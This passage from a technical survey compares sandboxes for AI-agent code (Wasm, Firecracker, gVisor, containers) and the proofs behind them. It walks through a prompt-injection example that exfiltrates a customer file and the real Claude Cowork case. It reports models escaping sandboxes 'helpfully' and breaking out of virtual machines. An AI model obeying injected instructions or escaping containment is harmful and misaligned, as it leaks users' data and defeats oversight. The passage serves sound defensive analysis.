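Wasm is more common for the tools that agents call. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes Wassette, which lets an agent download tools as Wasm components and run them in Wasmtime. Tools start with no file or network access. In Microsoft's example, a tool needs to fetch a web page, so the agent asks the user to allow access to that page's domain. A copy of the project's description on Gitpedia's *Wassette* page warns that Wassette is not ready for production and lists version 0.4.0, from February 2026, as the latest release. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examines IronClaw, an AI agent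 that also runs some of its tools in Wasm and limits them to a workspace folder and a list of approved web addresses.

This division makes sense because a tool's author can compile the tool for Wasm in advance and knows what access it needs, while a script that a model has just written may need almost anything.

None of these companies' documents mentions a component proved to confine code. Wassette comes closest among the Wasm systems, because it runs on Wasmtime, whose compiler is partly verified. Firecracker has a few machine-checked properties, but they don't amount to a proof of isolation. *Using Kani to Validate Security Boundaries in AWS Firecracker* (2023) describes Amazon Web Services' automated checks on parts of Firecracker's device code and on the code that limits a virtual machine's input and output.

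*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a proposal for AI agents in finance, calls Wasm a "mathematically secure sandbox". That fairly describes the language's rules up to version 2.0, but not any runtime in common use.

### Comparing the options

A container is an ordinary process with a restricted view of the system. It shares the host's kernel, so a single kernel bug can be enough for code to escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out. gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls in its own kernel, which runs as a normal program. In a virtual machine, the untrusted code has its own complete kernel and can reach the host only through virtual hardware, which Firecracker keeps to a minimum.

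| Sandbox | Start-up time | Compatibility | What must be correct | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasm in Wasmtime | Under 2 ms for a small precompiled program | Needs a Wasm build; Python loses threads and some packages | Wasmtime, including about 200,000 lines of Cranelift, plus host functions and the host kernel | The language up to 2.0; most ARM64 rules for Wasm 1.0 arithmetic and memory, in an older version |
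| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | About 125 ms, or less from a snapshot | Ordinary Linux programs | Firecracker, the host kernel's virtualisation code and the processor | A few properties of Firecracker's device and rate-limiting code |
| gVisor | About 0.3 seconds from a snapshot | Most Linux programs, but slower with many system calls | gVisor's kernel and the parts of the host kernel it uses | No known proof |
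| Container | Usually under a second if its files are already on the machine | Ordinary Linux programs | Most of the host kernel | No known proof |

The start-up times were measured on different machines, so they are only a rough guide. Wasm's figure also applies only to small programs. In tests for *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025), Wasmtime started simple functions fastest, but its start-up time grew as the code became more complex, while Firecracker's stayed steadier.

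For data analysis, the sandbox's own start-up time hardly matters. Sivaraman and colleagues found that importing already-installed copies of pandas, PyTorch and NLTK, a language-processing package, took between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds each. Restoring a saved copy of a gVisor sandbox with the package already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A host running pandas would therefore gain more from a good set of saved copies than from switching to Wasm.

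Wasm has an advantage for short tasks, but it may not last. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and small virtual machines can add disproportionate overhead to a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. However, *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) presents a virtual machine that starts in a few milliseconds because its network and file-system code runs in a second machine, which all of one customer's programs share. Programs in C, C++ and Rust need only recompiling to run on it.

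The amount of code a host must trust also depends on how a product uses its sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a filter limited Firecracker to 55 of the host's system calls and gVisor to 84. Daytona's containers had no such filter because Daytona started them in privileged mode, which turns off the usual one.

### Wasm inside a virtual machine

A host can also combine two kinds of sandbox. Microsoft's *Hyperlight Wasm* describes a tiny virtual machine with only memory and a processor, and no operating system or virtual devices. Wasmtime runs the untrusted program inside it. Microsoft says the virtual machine starts in 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with at least 125 for a conventional one. It can also run Python if the developer includes an interpreter.

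An attacker would have to escape from Wasmtime and then from the virtual machine to reach the host. The Cranelift bugs that Wasmtime's developers fixed in 2026 would each have allowed only the first escape. An operator who can't wait for a verified compiler can get much of the same protection by adding a second barrier that fails for different reasons.

The two layers can also do different jobs, with virtual machines separating customers and Wasm separating the tools of a single agent. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, code that escapes Wasm exposes only that customer's data. Separate machines also reduce timing leaks between customers, although providers still have to avoid running different customers' machines on the same processor core at once. Inside each machine, Wasm can prevent a faulty spreadsheet tool from reading the mail tool's password.

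heise online's *Hyperlight meets WebAssembly* reported that Hyperlight Wasm was still experimental when Microsoft released it. It had no ready-made host-side WASI functions, so developers had to write their own. This lets them control what a program can do, but it puts new, unproved code in the same place where Wasmer's directory bug occurred. The first version ran only on x86-64, so the ARM64 proofs for Cranelift did not apply to it.

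### When attackers can search for bugs

AI-generated code can be hostile even if the user is not. Someone may hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent may also work around a restriction to finish its task, and Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to do so.

Models are also becoming good at finding the bugs needed to escape. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports three escapes by a model from an ordinary virtual machine, although the first attempt only crashed the host. It reports no escapes from Firecracker.

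Proofs are more valuable when AI models can search for flaws. Many hosts could tolerate an obscure flaw when only a few experts had the skill and time to find it. They can't rely on that if a model can keep searching for hours at little cost. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws for every possible input, so searching for flaws in that class is useless as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

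Attackers can then turn to the code outside the proof, which contained nearly all the bugs found in the April 2026 search. A proof therefore helps most when the remaining trusted code is small. Firecracker's record in the Trail of Bits test suggests that keeping the code small helps even without a proof, though one failed search is weak evidence. Willison's unsuccessful challenge to a model to break his sandbox is also weak evidence.

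Faster attacks also make slow updates more dangerous. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that E2B's default setup for customers who run their own servers had used the same version of Firecracker for 399 days. A proof can reduce the number of urgent updates, but operators still have to install the rest.

### A script with a mail tool and a customer file

Suppose a company asks an agent to remind customers whose contracts are about to expire. The agent writes a Python script and runs it in a Wasm sandbox. Assume that every proof the sandbox needs exists and is correct, including proofs of the compiler and the WASI calls. The script can read one file, `customers.csv`, and call one function that the company has added:

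```
send_mail(recipient, subject, body)
```

One "customer" is an attacker who has written instructions in the notes field to send the whole file to an outside address for checking. The agent reads the note, mistakes it for part of the task, and writes a script that sends the file. The script is allowed to read the file and to call `send_mail`, so the company loses its customer list even though every memory access stays inside the sandbox.

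| Possible harm | Do the proofs exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Reading the mail server's password directly from the host's memory | Yes |
| Overwriting the host's data or jumping into its code | Yes |
| Opening a file outside the permitted directory | Yes, with a proof like WaVe's |
| Sending the customer file to a stranger | No |
| Sending customers false information | No |
| Sending thousands of unwanted messages | No, unless the mail function has a proved limit |
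| Running forever | No, unless the proofs also cover time limits |
| Revealing the password through timing | No, unless the proofs also cover speculative execution |

Something similar happened in a real product, Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine could contact only approved internet addresses, including that of Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. A proof of WaVe's network policy would not have helped, because that policy also checks only the address.

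Anthropic fixed the problem by rejecting any request without the virtual machine's own access token. It says that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable and that the failure was in a network filter it had written itself. For a company in this position, proving the memory sandbox correct would strengthen the layer that was already strongest.

Asking the user to approve each action is not a reliable alternative. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests added up. Wassette's access requests could have the same problem.

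The company in the example could instead replace `send_mail` with a narrower function:

```
send_reminder(customer_number)
```

The host would look up the address and write the message from a fixed template. The script could still remind the wrong customer, but it couldn't choose the recipient's address or put the file in the message. The company could also prove that the function sends each message to the address on the customer's record and includes only that customer's details, because this rule is precise and the function's only input is a number. However, the agent could no longer write a personal reply.

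### Provable safety and the sandbox

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than sandboxes. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue for building powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements. They reason that even a system far more intelligent than people can't do what is mathematically impossible, but might find a way around any other safeguard. They expect AI to find the proofs, which people could then check with simple software. Their plan includes proof-carrying code.

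*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety guarantee for AI into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof of LFI's checker is a small example of the same structure. Its world model is Arm's description of a processor, its specification forbids successful accesses outside the sandbox, and its verifier is an SMT solver.

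Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, such as those in a program, but not about the physical world. To prove that an AI's actions won't cause an epidemic, for example, researchers would need a detailed model of human biology and accurate data for it. Dickson doubts that AI will supply these soon.

Ammann, who co-wrote the framework with Dalrymple, answered this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Part of the answer is that an incomplete model can still be useful. It can allow for uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and developers can begin with narrow uses where good models are possible.

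The history of sandbox proofs partly supports both sides. A processor is much easier to model than a human body, yet the models behind RockSalt and VeriWasm both contained mistakes. A model of society would probably contain many more, and they would be harder to find. But researchers fixed the errors they found in RockSalt's model, which made it a better basis for a proof.

A sandbox proof also avoids having to predict what an AI will do, which is the hardest part of the problem. vWasm's theorem covers every program, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it, how capable the author was, or what the author intended. Such a proof is useful even if nobody ever proves anything about how a general AI system behaves.

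With the proof, developers also have fewer dangers to consider. The company in the example can concentrate on one file, one mail function and the known gaps, such as timing, instead of everything the host process can do. *Type-Checked Compliance* goes beyond confinement by having Lean check an agent's actions against formal financial rules.

Such rules can prevent only harms that someone can define precisely. If a script produces a report that a manager acts on, no rule about memory, files or recipients can establish that the report is true.
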